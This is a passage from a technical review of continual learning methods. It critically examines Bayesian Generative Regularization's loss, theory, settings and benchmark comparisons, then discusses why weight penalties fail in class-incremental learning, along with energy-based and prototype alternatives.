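6. At the end of the task, store $q_t$ as the next prior and discard the data.

The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L = \nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(q_t \,\|\, q_{t-1}) - \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(k \mid x) + \gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(x,k)}\left[\nabla_\theta f_k(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{D_t}\left[\nabla_\theta f_k(x)\right]\right)$$

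The first two parts of BGR's loss are the KL term and the label loss from VCL. The third is contrastive divergence for images and labels together, weighted by $\gamma$, so BGR is the same as VCL when $\gamma = 0$.

For a real image with scores (2, 0) whose correct label is the first, the label loss is already low and pushes the first score up with a force of only 0.12. With $\gamma = 1$, the generative term adds an upward force of 1 to that score, however confident the network is. For a synthetic image generated with the second label, it pushes the second score down with the same force. The two forces cancel only when the real and synthetic images have the same effect on the weights on average, so the network keeps learning about the images long after it can classify them.

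### What the loss rewards

Chen and colleagues begin with a different objective, in which a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 appears to balance three aims:

$$(1-\lambda)\log p(x,k) + \lambda\log p(k \mid x) + \lambda\log p(x)$$

The last two terms add up to $\lambda\log p(x,k)$, so the whole expression equals the joint log-likelihood $\log p(x,k)$ for every value of $\lambda$. Therefore $\lambda$ does not control any trade-off between the terms.

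Chen and colleagues then relax this objective and introduce $\gamma$ in place of $\lambda$, which gives the gradient above. Apart from the KL term, the loss they train is therefore

$$-\log p(k \mid x) - \gamma\log p(x,k) = -(1+\gamma)\log p(k \mid x) - \gamma\log p(x)$$

The label term has weight $1+\gamma$ and the image term has weight $\gamma$, so the labels have twice the weight of the images at $\gamma = 1$ and six times the weight at $\gamma = 0.2$. The joint likelihood weights the two terms equally, and no value of $\gamma$ reproduces that. BGR is therefore not Bayes' rule applied to a model of images and labels, and is better described as a classifier with a generative penalty.

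At $\gamma = 1$, the loss also counts each label twice but the KL term to the prior only once. For the label part of the loss, this is like running VCL with the KL term halved. Loo and colleagues found that reducing the KL term improved VCL on all their benchmarks, so some of BGR's advantage over VCL might come from this reweighting rather than from modelling images. Running VCL with a doubled label loss would separate the two effects. The second copy of the label term is also less reliable than the first because it depends on the biased sampler.

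### Does the generative term justify the factorisation?

Chen and colleagues have two arguments for adding a generative term. One is about features. A classifier that only has to tell a 7 from a 9 can rely on a few strokes, while a network that has to generate both digits must represent all of them. The other is Proposition 1, which lets VCL treat the shared layers $\theta_S$ and the head $\theta_t$ as independent given the data if the joint distribution of head, shared layers and data is the product of $p(\theta_S)$, $p(D_{1:t} \mid \theta_S)$ and $p(\theta_t \mid D_{1:t})$.

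Chen and colleagues interpret the middle factor as requiring the shared layers to be able to generate the data, so they add the generative loss.

But the loss doesn't train the shared layers to generate anything by themselves. The score $f_k(x)$ is the output of the head, so the model of the images, $p(D \mid \theta_S, \theta_t)$, depends on both the shared weights and the head weights. In the earlier example with one shared weight $s$ and one head weight $h$, an energy computed from the output depends only on the product $h \cdot s$. The generative term, like the label loss, is therefore the same for $s = 1, h = 2$ as for $s = 2, h = 1$, so it can't correct the stored head when a later task moves $s$.

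The condition also covers the data of all tasks so far, whereas the generative loss for task $t$ uses only the images in $D_t$. While the network learns to generate 2s and 3s, this loss does not train it to keep generating the 0s and 1s of the first task. It can forget how to generate those digits as easily as how to classify them, and only the KL term protects against this.

The 2020 version instead states the condition as a theorem. The factorisation holds if $\theta_S = f(D_{1:t})$ for some invertible function $f$, so that the data and the shared weights determine each other. The proof is correct, but it uses only the assumption that the data determine the shared weights. Under that assumption, knowing those weights as well as the data adds no information about the head. But the shared weights then have no uncertainty once the data are known, so there would be no reason to give each of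 them a standard deviation, as BGR does.

A network of this size can't achieve the second half. The training images for one pair of MNIST digits contain more than nine million pixel values, and the network that Chen and colleagues used for split digits has about 267,000 shared weights. Recovering the images from the weights would also defeat the purpose of deleting them. So the theory doesn't explain why BGR should work. The case for the method depends on the argument about features, a claim about what networks learn in practice that experiments can test.

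### Settings

The table lists the main settings from the 2020 version. The average number of steps before a reset follows from the steps per update and the refresh rate, which is the probability that a run starts from noise instead of a stored image.

| Setting | Permuted MNIST | Split MNIST | Split Fashion-MNIST | CUB birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling steps per update | 60 | 60 | 5 | 20 |
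| Images in the buffer | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 200 |
| Refresh rate | 5% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Average steps before a reset | 1,200 | 120 | 100 | 400 |
| Generative weight $\gamma$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Step size $\alpha$ | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Noise $\sigma$ | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Draws of the weights | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 |

To choose the number of sampling steps, Chen and colleagues tried values from 10 to 100 on a small part of the data and stopped once the synthetic images looked like the real ones. They don't explain why they used 5 steps for Fashion-MNIST, which is outside that range. More steps work better but take longer. According to Grathwohl and colleagues, each sampling step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so 60 steps make an update many times slower, and BGR trains several times more slowly than VGR. Chen and colleagues chose the refresh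 rate from 5%, 20% and 50% on validation data. They found that three draws of the weights were enough, though more were better.

Grathwohl and colleagues found no general recipe for the buffer's size or refresh rate, both of which affected stability. In their CIFAR-10 runs, new images in the buffer nearly always looked like frogs and old ones like cars, so the model had come to base an image's content on its age. A low refresh rate gives the sampler time to produce detailed images, but it also leaves more old images in the buffer.

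### Signs of failure

When training goes well, real and synthetic images have similar scores. If the synthetic scores are far lower, the two are very easy to tell apart and the network learns little from comparing them. Occasionally the buffer supplies an image with an extremely low score, whose gradient is orders of magnitude larger than the others, and training diverges. Grathwohl and colleagues saw this regularly. Clipping the gradients, clipping the scores and skipping odd images either failed to stabilise training or made the model worse. A lower learning rate and more sampling steps helped. Early in training, they often restarted from a saved copy with a new random seed.

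Knopov (2026), in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with 40 sampling steps from the start, the setting that Grathwohl and colleagues had used to rescue late runs. One run reached 92.88% accuracy, almost exactly the published figure. Then all four runs collapsed, between epochs 115 and 132, two of them with the usual sampler and two with an alternative that proved no better. Knopov recorded these values:

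| Quantity | Stable training | During the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Score of real images minus score of synthetic images | about −0.01 | +36 to +38 |
| Largest gradient norm in an epoch | 32 or less | 75,000 to 84,000 |
| Test accuracy | above 90% | 12% to 24% |

The collapse took less than one epoch, and the learning rate had already dropped to its lowest value. Nearly all of the change in the score difference came from the synthetic images, which is consistent with a bad image in the buffer, though Knopov didn't keep the records that would identify it. Anyone training this way should log the score difference and the gradient norm for every batch and save copies often. In continual learning, a collapse on the third task also wrecks the shared layers that the first two depend on. BGR helps here because training can safely restart from the posterior stored after the second task, as long as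 the third task's data are still available.

As safeguards, Du and Mordatch limit how steeply each layer's output can change and add a small penalty on the size of the scores. Grathwohl and colleagues agreed that such terms can increase stability but were unsure how else they affect the model. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) reports that later methods have made training more stable and less computationally demanding, either by improving the sampling loop or by replacing it with a trained generator.

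Training can also fail without collapsing if the classifier models the wrong parts of its inputs. An energy-based classifier learns whatever accounts for the pixels, which in most photographs is largely the background. Chen and colleagues blacked out the backgrounds of the CUB photographs because the network would otherwise learn to generate them, which does not reduce forgetting. Grathwohl and colleagues saw a related effect on CIFAR-10, where the highest-scoring images within a class had white backgrounds and a centred object, and the lowest-scoring had colourful backgrounds such as forest.

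Looking at samples from the buffer reveals this problem quickly, and Chen and colleagues used the same check to set the number of sampling steps. This check works only for data that a person can judge by eye. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* notes that researchers have developed and tested these models almost entirely on images, so for medical records or sensor readings there is little guidance for choosing the settings or noticing that the model has learned the wrong thing.

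## What the experiments on Bayesian Generative Regularization show

The theory behind BGR doesn't explain why it should work, so the case for it depends on the 2021 experiments. Chen and colleagues tested it on Permuted MNIST, Split MNIST, Split Fashion-MNIST and the CUB bird photographs, training the same network with every method on each benchmark. For Permuted MNIST and Split MNIST they used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units. For Split Fashion-MNIST they used four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and for CUB a 16-layer residual network, in which blocks of layers add their output to their input. The Permuted MNIST network had a single head. On the other three benchmarks each task had its own head, so the network was always given the task an image came from.

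The table gives average accuracy (in per cent) over all tasks after training on the last one. VGR is the replay method that stores a GAN for each old task.

| Benchmark | Plain sequential training | EWC | VCL | VGR | BGR | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 37 | 87.5 | 92.3 | 70.5 | 92.7 | 99.3 |
| Split MNIST | 90 | 97.4 | 98.2 | 97.7 | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| Split Fashion-MNIST | 74.6 | 82.2 | 76.9 | 86.2 | 97.2 | 99.3 |
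| CUB birds | 65.2 | 67.2 | 67.4 | 76.8 | 78.8 | 88.3 |

BGR ranks first or ties for first among the continual learning methods on every benchmark. On Fashion-MNIST, plain sequential training scores 24.7 points lower than joint training, and BGR recovers 22.6 of those points. On the bird benchmark, the gap is 23.1 points and BGR recovers 13.6.

### What the headline gains compare

Chen and colleagues claim in their abstract that BGR beats the baseline methods by more than 15% on Fashion-MNIST and 10% on CUB. These figures are percentage points and exclude VGR. The 15-point lead is over EWC, and the lead over VCL on CUB is 11.4 points. BGR leads VGR by 11 points on Fashion-MNIST and 2 on CUB. Chen and colleagues made the same claim in an earlier version of the paper, when their table had no generative baseline, and kept it after adding VGR.

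The two-point lead on the CUB bird dataset could easily be chance. CUB has about 11,800 photographs, or roughly 59 per species. With 40 per species used for training and 10 for validation, about ten are left for testing, or 1,000 in all. At an accuracy near 78%, the choice of test images alone gives a standard error of about 1.3 points, and differences between training runs add to the uncertainty.

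BGR does about as well as VCL on Split MNIST and Permuted MNIST. The improved VCL of Swaroop and colleagues (2019) had already reached 98.5% and 93% on these benchmarks, slightly more than BGR on both. The case for the generative term therefore depends on the Fashion-MNIST and bird experiments, and on how well the baselines ran there.

### How good the baselines were

The earlier version of the paper used the original VCL, which scored 91.7% on Permuted MNIST and 96.7% on Split MNIST. For the 2021 version, Chen and colleagues switched to the improved VCL, which scored 92.3% and 98.2% and eliminated BGR's lead on Split MNIST. But the VCL scores on Fashion-MNIST and the bird benchmark are identical in both versions. They probably come from the original VCL, in which case Chen and colleagues didn't test the improved one on the two benchmarks where BGR's advantage is large.

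Other researchers have got much better results from VCL on Fashion-MNIST. Rudner, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning via Sequential Function-Space Variational Inference*, list it at 89.6% without stored data, with a standard error of 1.75 points. This is 12.7 points above the score in the BGR comparison, although their network was fully connected rather than convolutional. Farquhar and Gal found that all the methods they compared did about equally well on Fashion-MNIST with separate heads, though VCL did slightly worse without a coreset.

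The same method can score very differently from paper to paper even on an easy benchmark. These are results for Split MNIST with separate heads and no stored images:

| Source | VCL | EWC |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 97.0% | 63.1% |
| van de Ven and Tolias | not tested | 98.6% |
| Loo and colleagues | 92.4% | 94.0% (single penalty) |
| Chen and colleagues | 98.2% | 97.4% |

*EVCL* (2024), which combines VCL with EWC, reports 94% for VCL and 88% for EWC on the same benchmark, and presents its own 98.4% as a clear improvement. Van de Ven and Tolias got their high EWC score by searching penalty strengths several orders of magnitude above the usual ones, to make up for the tiny Fisher information on such easy tasks. Chen and colleagues list BGR's settings for every benchmark but not the penalty strength they used for EWC, so EWC's 82.2% on Fashion-MNIST may also be too low.

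VGR's 70.5% on Permuted MNIST also looks wrong. Farquhar and Gal had reported that VGR does well on this benchmark, averaged over ten runs. Van de Ven and Tolias got 95.1% from generative replay, and even their plain sequential training did better than 70.5%. The type of generator may be one reason. Van de Ven and Tolias used a variational autoencoder (VAE), while VGR uses GANs, and Dzemidovich and Gepperth (2022) found in *An empirical comparison of generators in replay-based continual learning* that VAEs generally suit continual learning better. If the GANs in the BGR comparison were badly trained, that would explain part of BGR's 11-point lead over VGR on Fashion-MNIST.

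### Testing the two parts separately

BGR without its generative term is VCL. Chen and colleagues also ran the reverse ablation, an ordinary network trained with the generative loss but with no distribution over the weights and no KL term. In another variant, they added L2 regularisation, a quadratic penalty on the weights, as a rough substitute for the KL term.

| Method | Split Fashion-MNIST | CUB birds |
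|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 74.6% | 65.2% |
| VCL | 76.9% | 67.4% |
| Generative loss alone | 87.9% | 74.0% |
| Generative loss and L2 | 90.9% | 72.8% |
| BGR | 97.2% | 78.8% |

The generative loss alone adds 13.3 points on Fashion-MNIST and 8.8 on the birds. This is the best evidence in the paper that modelling the inputs reduces forgetting, because nothing else in that version protects the old tasks. BGR's double counting of labels can't explain the gain, since that version has no KL term to outweigh.

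Chen and colleagues also claim that the two parts reinforce each other. On Fashion-MNIST, VCL alone gains 2.3 points and the two parts' separate gains add up to 15.6, while BGR, which combines them, gains 22.6. On the birds, the separate gains add up to 11.0 and BGR gains 13.6. The arithmetic is right, but there are three reasons to doubt the conclusion.

Counting the labels twice could produce the extra gain, since in the full method it acts like a smaller KL term. Chen and colleagues didn't run VCL with a doubled label loss, which would have shown how much of the gain doesn't depend on images.

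The claim also depends on the weak VCL score. If VCL alone had reached the 89.6% that Rudner and colleagues list, its gain would have been 15 points. The separate gains would add up to 28.3 points, which is more than BGR's 22.6 and would take the total past 100%. The 89.6% comes from a different network, so it can't directly replace the 76.9%, but the reinforcement could disappear with a better baseline.

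On the bird dataset, the extra gain is 2.6 points, but results like these may vary by about that much. The ablation table lists joint training at 91.0% and the main table lists it at 88.3%, a 2.7-point difference that nobody has explained.

The ablation gives little evidence about why the combination works. Chen and colleagues suggest that the generative term helps the posterior capture the link between the heads and the shared layers. If so, it should help most on tasks with separate heads. It adds 0.4 points on Permuted MNIST, which has one head, and a lot on Fashion-MNIST and the birds, which have separate heads. It adds nothing on Split MNIST, which also has separate heads, but VCL is already within a point of joint training there, so that result is weak evidence for or against the explanation.

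### Narrow and broad features

Chen and colleagues' other explanation concerns the features a network learns. A classifier trained only on labels learns just the few strokes that separate a 7 from a 9, and small weight changes during the next task can destroy these features. A network that also generates the digits should learn more features, so some would survive.

In one experiment, a network was trained to separate 7s from 9s and then trained on another task. With plain training, accuracy on the 7s and 9s fell from 99.7% to 54.2%, hardly better than guessing. With Bayesian Generative Regularization (BGR), it fell to 95.0%. In the plainly trained network, the 20% of pixels that contributed most to the output lay mostly on the top bar of the 7 and the lower left curve of the 9. With BGR, they were spread along the whole stroke.

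They found these pixels with Integrated Gradients, a method that fades the image in from a blank one and adds up how strongly the output responds to each pixel along the way. For pixel $i$ of image $x$, blank image $x'$ and output $f$, the contribution is

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + a(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

The contributions of all pixels add up to the total change in the output between the blank image and the real one.

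Such a map may be misleading for a network like BGR. Suppose an image has two pixels, both equal to 1, and a classifier's score for "7" is $4x_1$ while its score for "9" is always 0. The classifier gives "7" a probability of 98%, and the pixels contribute 4 and 0 to the score for "7". If we add $4x_2$ to both scores, the difference between them is still $4x_1$, so the probabilities stay the same for every possible image. But the pixels now contribute 4 and 4 to the score for "7", so the map covers both, even though the second pixel still has no effect on the label.

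*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows more generally that adding the same function of the image to every class score can change the gradients arbitrarily without changing any prediction. BGR's generative loss trains this shared part of the scores, because it determines the probability the model assigns to an image. On CIFAR-100, Srinivas and Fleuret found that training a classifier's scores to fit the distribution of the images made its gradient maps more structured, and that worsening the fit made the maps deteriorate. The better fit lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2% in their main run. So generative training should produce broader maps like BGR's whether or not the classifier relies on more of the digit.

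The objection depends on which output Chen and colleagues used, and they mention only "the output of the model". If it was the label probability, adding the same amount to every score would leave the map unchanged. But a second problem would remain, because Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods of this type, including Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing at inferring a network's behaviour, even for moderately rich classes of model. They recommend defining the question first and then running the model repeatedly to answer it.

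Here that would mean covering part of each digit and measuring accuracy. If BGR's features are broader, it should still recognise a 7 with its top bar covered when the plain classifier doesn't. Srinivas and Fleuret advise judging such tests by the probabilities or the accuracy, since the raw scores also reflect the image model. A linear probe on the shared layers after the second task would then show whether the broad features survive, which a map made from a few digits can't establish. The explanation depends on their surviving.

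Chen and colleagues write in their introduction that VCL models tend to use limited parts of an object, but the maps also leave out VCL, comparing only a plainly trained network and BGR. The KL term alone might account for much of the difference between 54.2% and 95.0%. The network also draws rather poor digits. Chen and colleagues concede that its samples don't follow the data perfectly, and note that others used networks with about 20 times more parameters to generate clear CIFAR-10 images. The generative loss may help for some reason other than teaching the network complete strokes.

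### Time and storage

BGR took 3,097 seconds to train, about five and a half times as long as VGR's 564, but it needs no separate generator. Chen and colleagues put BGR's network at 220,000 parameters. When they shrank VGR's GAN to about that size on Split MNIST, VGR's accuracy fell from 97.7% to 88%. The layer sizes they list for BGR come to about 267,000 shared weights. BGR stores a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, which still takes far less memory than a GAN for every old task.

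They also retrained VGR's classifier from scratch on the replayed images at each new task, and accuracy dropped to 66%. They conclude that generation works best with a classifier that carries over from task to task. A simpler explanation is that their GAN images were bad, since a fresh classifier trained on good imitations would come close to joint training. Van de Ven and Tolias got 99.5% on this benchmark by replaying images from a single VAE, which has about a million weights, judging by its layer sizes.

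Chen and colleagues also compared BGR with GDumb, a deliberately simple method that Prabhu, Torr and Dokania introduced in 2020. It keeps a balanced sample of old images and, when it needs a classifier, trains a new network on that sample alone. With 5,000 stored images, GDumb scored 98.5% on MNIST, against BGR's 98.2%. On Fashion-MNIST, it needed 7,500 images, an eighth of the training set, to match BGR's 97.2%. Chen and colleagues don't say whether GDumb knew which task each test image came from, which would make the problem much easier.

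BGR keeps no real images, so it is the one to use for someone who has to delete them. It still needs storage during training, when it holds the old posterior alongside the new one and a buffer of synthetic images. That buffer held 10,000 images on both benchmarks, more than GDumb's sample. Only the posterior has to be kept from one task to the next. GDumb is far simpler to run for anyone who is allowed to keep a few thousand real images.

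### What has happened since 2021

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of BGR or a later comparison that reran it, although a thesis or workshop paper may have been overlooked. Rudner and colleagues compare methods on the same benchmarks but leave BGR out. The lack of replication matters because results in this area don't always hold up. In *Task agnostic continual learning with Pairwise layer architecture*, Keskinen (2024) couldn't get good results from UCB, another Bayesian method, whose published code was incomplete. He notes that the team behind the VariGrow method couldn't either.

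Later methods have also beaten BGR's best result. The next table gives accuracy on Split Fashion-MNIST with separate heads. S-FSVI, from Rudner and colleagues, keeps a distribution over the weights but penalises changes in the distribution of the network's outputs.

| Method | Stored old images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BGR (2021) | No | 97.2% |
| VCL with coreset | Yes | 98.6% |
| FROMP | Yes | 99.0% |
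| S-FSVI | No | 99.5% |
| Keskinen's sparse networks | No | 98.6% to 99.1% |

Without stored images, S-FSVI checks the old outputs only on images from the current task. This is enough on Fashion-MNIST, because different kinds of clothing look somewhat alike. On Permuted MNIST, where the shuffled images have nothing in common, this version scored 84.1%, well below BGR's 92.7%. Learning without forgetting also checks old outputs on new images and has the same weakness. Van de Ven and Tolias found that it scored 99.6% on Split MNIST but 72.6% on Permuted MNIST, which was worse than plain sequential training. BGR's accuracy varies less between the two kinds of benchmark.

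Keskinen's result weakens the case for BGR more. He used no replay, no generator and no penalty at task boundaries. In his networks, only the most active hidden units in each layer pass on a signal. He trained them on each image once with Adagrad, an optimiser that lowers a weight's learning rate as its past gradients add up, and averaged his results over 30 runs with shuffled task orders. If a sparse network and a common optimiser nearly solve the benchmark, a score of 97.2% is weak evidence for BGR, which takes dozens of times more computation per update. The benchmark is mostly useful for identifying methods that fail on it.

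Researchers have kept working on the idea of one network that both classifies and generates. *Joint Diffusion models in Continual Learning* (2024) trains a single diffusion model on the sum of a generative and a classification loss, as BGR does with its energy-based model. But it also replays generated images and trains the new model to imitate the old one, and it attributes its retention to both joint modelling and imitation. *LSEBMCL* (2025) attaches an energy-based model to the language model Mistral 7B as an outer generator, so, unlike in BGR, the classifier doesn't also have to generate.

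Chen and colleagues used one value of $\gamma$ per benchmark and don't report how accuracy changes with it, so their experiments don't show whether forgetting falls steadily as the generative share grows. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) moves an energy-based classifier step by step from a purely discriminative objective to a purely generative one, with the architecture, scale and data held fixed. It studies how closely models agree with people rather than forgetting, but the same design, applied to a sequence of tasks, would answer the question for BGR.

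### Judging a similar claim

The following checks need only the paper, a few others on the same benchmark and, for the last three, some computing time.

1. Find out which method the headline gain refers to, and recompute it against the best method in the table that obeys the same rules.
2. Look up the baselines' scores in other papers. If they are several points higher there, look for the reason in the penalty strength, the optimiser, the training time or the initial weights. Hsu and colleagues got much better baselines on Permuted MNIST just by starting the output heads from random values instead of zeros.
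3. Compare the gain with the spread between runs. If the paper gives none, treat differences of a point or two as ties.
4. Check what the test leaves out. Farquhar and Gal ask for tasks that resemble each other, one shared head, no task labels at test time, no free retraining on old tasks and more than two tasks. None of the four BGR benchmarks meets all five conditions.
5. See whether the ablation changes one thing at a time, including the relative weights of the loss terms.
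6. Run plain sequential training with a different optimiser, such as Adagrad. If it comes close to the new method, the benchmark is too easy to support the claim.
7. Test the proposed cause directly. For broad features, that means hiding parts of the input and probing the shared layers after later tasks.
8. Measure training time and peak memory for every method on the same machine, counting generators, buffers and stored posteriors.

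## Telling old classes from new ones

On three of BGR's four benchmarks, the network was given the task each test image came from. A machine that reads handwritten postcodes doesn't get this information. If it was trained on the digits in pairs, it must still distinguish a 1 from a 7, even though it learned them at different stages of training. In this class-incremental setting, a method that scores 98% with a separate head for each task can fall to 20%.

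### How the loss pushes old classes down

Part of the damage comes from the softmax loss. Suppose a network that can read 0s and 1s starts training on 2s and 3s, and it gives its first image of a 2 a score of 1 for "0", 3 for "1" and 0 for both new digits. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score is the label's predicted probability, minus 1 if the label is correct.

| Label | Score | Probability | Gradient with all four labels | Gradient with the new labels only |
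|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.11 | +0.11 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.81 | +0.81 | 0 |
| 2 (correct) | 0 | 0.04 | −0.96 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.04 | +0.04 | +0.50 |

This image therefore sharply lowers the score for "1", and the new data contain no 1s to raise it again. After enough images, the network predicts only new digits, whatever the input.

The gradients from new data are largest when the network is confidently wrong, which Farquhar and Gal expect when tasks resemble each other. They trained a network on the first five digits and measured the entropy of its early predictions on the other five (entropy is zero when a prediction is certain). The entropy averaged 0.003, compared with 0.453 when the new task was a shuffled version of the old one. The large gradients leave VCL's KL term with little influence early in training. Multiplying that term by 10, 100 or 1,000 didn't significantly improve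 accuracy, and Farquhar and Gal concluded that the term's gradient also points in the wrong direction.

The other cause, which would remain even with a gentler loss, is that training on tasks separately may not teach a network to tell old classes from new ones. Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019), in *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning*, imagine a network that learns to tell white cats from black cats and then white dogs from black dogs. It can solve both tasks by colour alone, so it has no need to learn the difference between a cat and a dog. Even a penalty that protects the old weights perfectly will only preserve a good colour detector.

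### Protected weights that still fail

Lesort and colleagues give a small example with four points in the plane and no hidden layers. Each class has a vector of two weights, and a point's score for a class is the dot product of the point and that vector. The first task has the points (−1, 1) in class 0 and (1, 1) in class 1, and training finds the vectors (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which then stay frozen. The second task has the points (0, −2) in class 2 and (−3, −2) in class 3, and training finds the vectors (1, 2) and (−1, 3).

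| Point | Correct class | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Score for 2 | Score for 3 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, −2) | 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −6 | 0 and 1 |
| (−3, −2) | 3 | 3 | −3 | −7 | −3 | 0 |

The network classifies every point correctly when it chooses only among the classes in that point's task, but it misclassifies every point when it chooses among all four classes, even though the old weights haven't changed.

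Even with the old vectors frozen, the new vectors (0, −1) and (−1, −0.5) would classify all four points correctly, so the errors don't come from a lack of room. Training didn't find these vectors because it compared class 2 only with class 3. Comparing the new points with all four classes would expose the errors in the last two rows, but it could still leave an old point wrong. For example, the vectors (3, −1) and (−1, −0.5) also classify both new points correctly, but they put (1, 1) in class 2. Nothing in the second dataset favours either solution.

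### What the argument proves

The general version concerns an inequality. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of an old image of class $i$, and let $A_i$ and $A_j$ be the output weights of its own class and of a new class. A correct answer needs

$$\phi(x)\cdot A_i > \phi(x)\cdot A_j$$

$A_j$ doesn't exist yet during the first task, and $x$ is no longer available during the second. A method that only protects weights can therefore never check the inequality, so it can't guarantee it. This doesn't prove that regularisation alone must fail, because the inequality may still hold by chance.

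The argument assumes that the tasks have no classes in common, that the network isn't given the task at test time, and that the penalty contains no information about the old inputs. It also assumes that each new class gets its output weights only when it arrives. This matters because if the network has all its outputs from the start and the softmax covers them all, training on the first task already lowers the scores of the unused classes on the old images. In the example, the old points would require any new vector $(a, b)$ to satisfy $a + b < 1$ and $b - a < 1$, and (3, −1) breaks the first condition. An exact Bayesian posterior would preserve both conditions without storing the points. Kessler and colleagues accordingly describe class-incremental learning as compatible with Bayesian updating. VCL's failure here therefore comes from its approximation, and Lesort and colleagues' proof doesn't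 explain it.

They also ran an experiment with three tasks of ten classes each, made from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and a set of handwritten Japanese characters. With a separate head for each task, EWC and two related methods did significantly better than plain sequential training. When the network had to choose among all 30 classes, these methods did hardly better than plain training, while replaying 100 stored images per class worked well. The researchers had tuned the penalty strengths with separate heads and reused them for the 30-way test, so this experiment alone doesn't rule out that a different strength would have helped.

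### The three settings compared

Farquhar and Gal had run a similar test on digits in 2018. With one ten-way head, VCL and EWC both forgot everything except the last pair of digits. VCL with a coreset of 40 images per task did better, but all the improvement came from the coreset. Their replay method, VGR, reached about 96% accuracy. A version shortened to ten minutes, including GAN training, still reached 90% and beat VCL. Going through all five tasks five times didn't solve the problem for the methods that rely on a prior.

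Van de Ven and Tolias made the fullest early comparison, averaging 20 runs and searching for the best penalty strength. The first three columns of figures are for Split MNIST. In the last column, the network must identify both the digit and the shuffle.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental | Class-incremental, Permuted MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 87.2% | 59.2% | 19.9% | 17.3% |
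| EWC | 98.6% | 64.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 99.1% | 65.4% | 20.0% | 29.3% |
| Learning without forgetting | 99.6% | 71.5% | 23.9% | 22.6% |
| Generative replay | 99.5% | 95.7% | 90.8% | 92.2% |
| iCaRL, 2,000 stored images | not applicable | not applicable | 94.6% | 94.9% |
| Joint training | 99.7% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 97.6% |

EWC and replay look equally good in the task-incremental column. In the class-incremental column, EWC scores about 71 points lower than replay and does no better than no protection. But EWC was not designed for the class-incremental test. *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection*, a 2025 comparison of 14 methods, notes that EWC, memory aware synapses and learning without forgetting all originally needed the task's identity at test time.

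Newer results have the same pattern. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) compares two weight penalties, EWC and synaptic intelligence, with DER++, a replay method that stored only 200 examples in these tests. DER++ scored 98.6% on task-incremental Split MNIST and 71.1% on the class-incremental version. The two scores were 95.4% and 62.3% on CIFAR-10, and 39.0% and 10.5% on Tiny-ImageNet. The weight penalties failed in the class-incremental tests even though the networks started from a pretrained encoder and so already had features good enough for every task. This suggests that the output layer alone can cause the failure.

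Penalties remain competitive when the network is given the task. *Layers Matter* (2026) compares EWC with replay on Split CIFAR-100. EWC scored between 45% and 57%, several times its usual class-incremental result, so the networks were almost certainly given the task. Replay scored higher on two large residual networks, but EWC scored higher on a small convolutional network, even when replay could store 6,200 images. On the smaller residual network, combining the two methods gave 59.3% accuracy, compared with 55.5% for EWC alone.

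### Leaving the absent classes alone

If the softmax loss pushes old scores down, an obvious repair is to leave the absent classes out of it. Li, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-Based Models for Continual Learning*, do this with an energy $E(x, y)$ for each pair of image and label, where low energy means a good match. For each image they pick one wrong label $y^-$ at random from the classes in the current batch and minimise

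$$E(x, y) - E(x, y^-)$$

When a batch contains only 2s and 3s, the loss gives no direct gradient to the energies for 0 and 1, though these can still change because the shared layers change. The network also takes the label as an input and turns it into a vector that strengthens some image features and weakens others. It then computes a single energy, so a new class only needs a new vector.

Li and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers with their loss, which separates its effect from that of the new architecture. All these scores are for class-incremental learning without replay.

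| Method | Split MNIST, usual loss | Split MNIST, their loss | CIFAR-10, usual loss | CIFAR-10, their loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 19.9% | 45.0% | 19.1% | 19.2% |
| EWC | 20.0% | 50.7% | 19.0% | 36.5% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 20.0% | 49.4% | 19.1% | 35.1% |
| Their full model | | 53.1% | | 38.8% |

On CIFAR-10, neither EWC nor the new loss helped by itself, but together they nearly doubled accuracy. EWC had been preserving useful information that the usual loss hid. Accuracy also depended heavily on which wrong labels the loss included. On CIFAR-100, the full model scored 8.1% when the loss covered every class seen so far, 29.0% when it covered the classes in the batch, and 30.3% with a single wrong label.

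This repair removes the downward push but doesn't compare old classes with new ones, which probably explains why accuracy on Split MNIST is only 53.1%, far below joint training. Another of their experiments supports this explanation, since the same model reached 81.8% when each digit faded in and out gradually, so that old and new digits shared batches for a while.

The energies in the main version of this model give probabilities over labels for a given image, so it is still a classifier with a different loss. Despite its name, and unlike BGR, it doesn't model the images themselves.

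### One prototype per class

After failing to achieve accurate inference over a network's weights, Kessler and colleagues applied Bayes' rule to only a small set of numbers per class. An ordinary network turns each image into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers for digits and clothing or 32 for colour photographs. They assume that the embeddings of a class scatter around a central point, the class's prototype, and keep a Gaussian distribution over its position.

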